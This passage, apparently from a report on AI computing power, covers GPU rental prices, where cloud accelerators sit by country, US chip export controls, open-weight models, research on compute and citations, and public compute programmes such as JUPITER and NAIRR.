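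Customers pay more for computing power on short contracts than on long ones. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared contracts by their yearly price per megawatt, which is enough power for several hundred GPUs. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million per megawatt, while five-year contracts with several providers brought in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Part of the gap is due to timing, since the cheapest of the long contracts, between the data-centre company IREN and Microsoft, dates from November 2025, before rents rose. Still, a large company that locked in five years of capacity then paid far less per megawatt than a start-up renting by the quarter in late 2026.

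By the autumn even the largest companies were rationing GPUs among their own staff. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. Less than two years later, Google cut the computing power of one of Shazeer's teams in favour of another project, and Shazeer left for OpenAI soon afterwards.

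Smaller companies looked for other ways to get computing power. San Francisco Compute, which rents out capacity in other people's data centres, searched rural America for unused machines and, according to QbitAI, found some in old chicken sheds. Y Combinator, an investor in very young companies, set up a GPU cluster for them in July. Another investor, Radical Ventures, helped its companies with supplier contracts. The start-up behind the AI assistant Instinct was in talks to raise $1 billion as it faced a shortage of capacity, according to The Information's *Why Compute Needs a Big Down Payment*. A start-up's access to GPUs therefore came to depend partly on its investors.

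Rents on some multi-year contracts fell sharply at the end of November, though Khanna was still describing large deposits in early December. The shortage matters most to firms that train models or run their own at a moderate scale. It would hardly affect the insurer, which can buy tokens instead.

### Where the cloud's GPUs are

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, each a cluster of large, connected sites. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) counted the regions of nine providers that together have about 70% of the world market. Of 225 regions, 132 had AI accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

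| Place | Cloud regions with AI accelerators |
| --- | --- |
| European Union | 27 |
| United States | 26 |
| China | 22 |
| Everywhere else | 57 |

These regions were in only 33 countries. In 24 of them, customers could rent chips suited to training, while the other nine offered only chips suited to inference. Brazil was the only one of the 33 in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

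The count treats a region with a few hundred GPUs the same as one with 100,000, so the EU's lead in the table doesn't show its share of computing power. It also leaves out neoclouds, small local providers and national supercomputers. But even when a country has a local region, the GPUs there can be fully booked.

A researcher in Nairobi can rent a GPU in Frankfurt, and for a training run the extra distance hardly matters. The obstacles are the price, which is the same in dollars even for a much poorer university, and sometimes laws that keep medical or government data inside the country. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) cites an estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI research community has enough computing power for complex tasks. It also contrasts six days for one round of an experiment in Africa with 30 minutes in the rich G7 countries. At six days a round, a researcher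 can try only about 60 ideas a year. The comparison between countries is rough, since people with better hardware also run different experiments.

Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three levels of control over computing power: whether the chips are inside the country, the nationality of the company that owns the data centre, and the nationality of the company that designs the chips. Only the United States, China and a few European countries have AI regions run by their own large cloud companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, estimates that American companies operate 48% of them by value. An American court or regulator may therefore have power over the company running a data centre that another country's government paid for.

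### Export controls

The US government restricts some countries' access to AI chips. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell the most powerful ones to China. Nvidia responded with weaker versions, including the H800 that DeepSeek used, and a year later the government restricted those as well. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced caps on chip sales to more than 100 countries, but the Trump administration dropped them before companies had to comply. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

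Controls on sales leave a gap, because a Chinese company can rent chips abroad that it cannot buy. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train models for weapons or military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote use of chips as it does exports. Such rules would be harder to enforce than a ban on shipments, which customs officers can inspect, because a cloud company has to find out who is really behind an account and perhaps what they are training.

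US export controls seem to have limited the scale of Chinese AI more than its quality. Chinese companies own only a small share of the world's AI compute, yet Stanford HAI counted 30 notable Chinese models in 2025 and 50 American ones. The American models generally took more compute to train, though companies disclose so little that the comparison is uncertain. Nobody can say how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, and China's government has also discouraged purchases of some Nvidia chips.

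*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* points out that the US government could also control chips already installed abroad by regulating the American companies that run some of the data centres there. Customers in those countries could then lose access to computing power.

### When renting and open weights are enough

Small users are in a better position than all this may suggest. At October's price of $2.74 an hour per GPU, renting four H100s for a month costs about $7,900. Buying four Blackwell GPUs with their share of a server costs around $240,000 on the assumptions used earlier. A small firm with one project can therefore rent hardware it could not justify buying, and stop paying when the project ends.

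Open-weight models save their users far more computing. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about as much arithmetic as four H100s could do in 67 years, and anyone can download the result. But its 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form, and four H100s have a total of 320 gigabytes of memory. A typical academic group therefore could not load the model on its usual hardware, and would have to use a smaller one, rent a bigger server or pay a company to run it.

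*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) argues that once a model's weights are free, users are limited by computing power, engineers and expertise, and well-funded users have more of all three. A hosted model avoids most of these limits, but the provider might change or withdraw it before another scientist can repeat an experiment that used it.

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that research can do without much compute, from a study of 13,921 conference papers. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful reported hardware accounted for 84 to 90% of the GPU capability but only 27 to 32% of the citations. If hardware made no difference, that fifth would have had about 20% of the citations. After adjusting for factors such as topic and year, the researchers found that ten times the hardware was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile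 points in a paper's citation ranking. Most highly cited papers came from outside the best-equipped group.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, also found that papers that used more computing power were cited more often. The two results are compatible, since computing power can be linked to citations and still explain little of why one paper is cited more than another.

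Only 38.5% of the papers in Chen and colleagues' sample gave both the type and the number of GPUs, and none of the measurements cover how long anyone used them. More importantly, the sample includes only published papers, so it leaves out experiments that groups abandoned for lack of GPUs. The study shows that researchers can do influential work on modest hardware, but not what they would have done with more.

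Modest hardware is enough for theory, for testing how finished models behave, for adapting them to a new language or a medical task, and for examining the inner workings of smaller open-weight models. A small group can also invent a method and try it on a small scale, but it cannot find out whether the method helps even more in a large model, as the transformer did, or retrain a large model on different data to see what changes. Similarly, most businesses can afford to use or adapt a model, but not to compete with the companies that make the best ones.

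### What public programmes deliver

Governments have responded with shared computers, which universities and sometimes small firms can use free or at a reduced price. The table compares some of the largest with Colossus 1, the SpaceX data centre that Anthropic rents.

| Programme or site | AI chips | Compared with Colossus 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 | 2% |
| Swiss AI Initiative | about 10,000 | 5% |
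| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | 11% |
| IndiaAI Mission, late 2025 | about 38,000 | 17% |
| Colossus 1, United States | about 220,000 | 100% |

The four public programmes together have about a third as many chips as this one commercial site. The comparison is approximate because India's total mixes several kinds of chip and JUPITER also runs climate models and other scientific simulations.

JUPITER is the largest machine in the EU's network of "AI factories", centres that give researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers and help in using them. By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 sites. The European Commission has also proposed up to five "gigafactories". Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips, making it nearly half the size of Colossus 1. Britain planned in 2025 to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030.

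In India, by contrast, private companies own the GPUs and the government subsidises the rent, which averaged about 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour in 2025. This arrangement is quick to set up, and users pay much less than the market price. But it adds to the supply of GPUs only if the companies buy more as a result, and otherwise just affects who gets the existing ones.

The United States has the largest commercial sites and a fairly small public programme. The pilot of its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer, by sharing out time on existing machines and resources contributed by companies. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to work out how a permanent version will run. The whole award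 would rent only about 1,460 H100s for a year at October's price, and it equals what Anthropic spends on computing in about eight hours.

These programmes have little computing power compared with a frontier developer, but much more than a team with four GPUs. If 1,000 teams shared JUPITER equally, each would have 24 GPUs all year. A single team using all of JUPITER at 40% utilisation could do the arithmetic for training DeepSeek-V3 in about four days, and one using all of Isambard-AI could do it in about 18. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take JUPITER more than three years. Public machines of this size therefore could not keep up with the frontier, but they could support the controlled experiments that academics now skip, and even train a useful open model, if the people in charge were willing to give one project a large share for weeks.

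How computing time is shared out matters as much as the number of chips. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at America's most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used about three quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer. Smaller institutions often lack the staff to write applications and prepare large jobs. Besiroglu and colleagues would give priority to work that companies have little reason to pay for, such as independent study of large models, research on their safety, and open models for neglected diseases or languages with few speakers.
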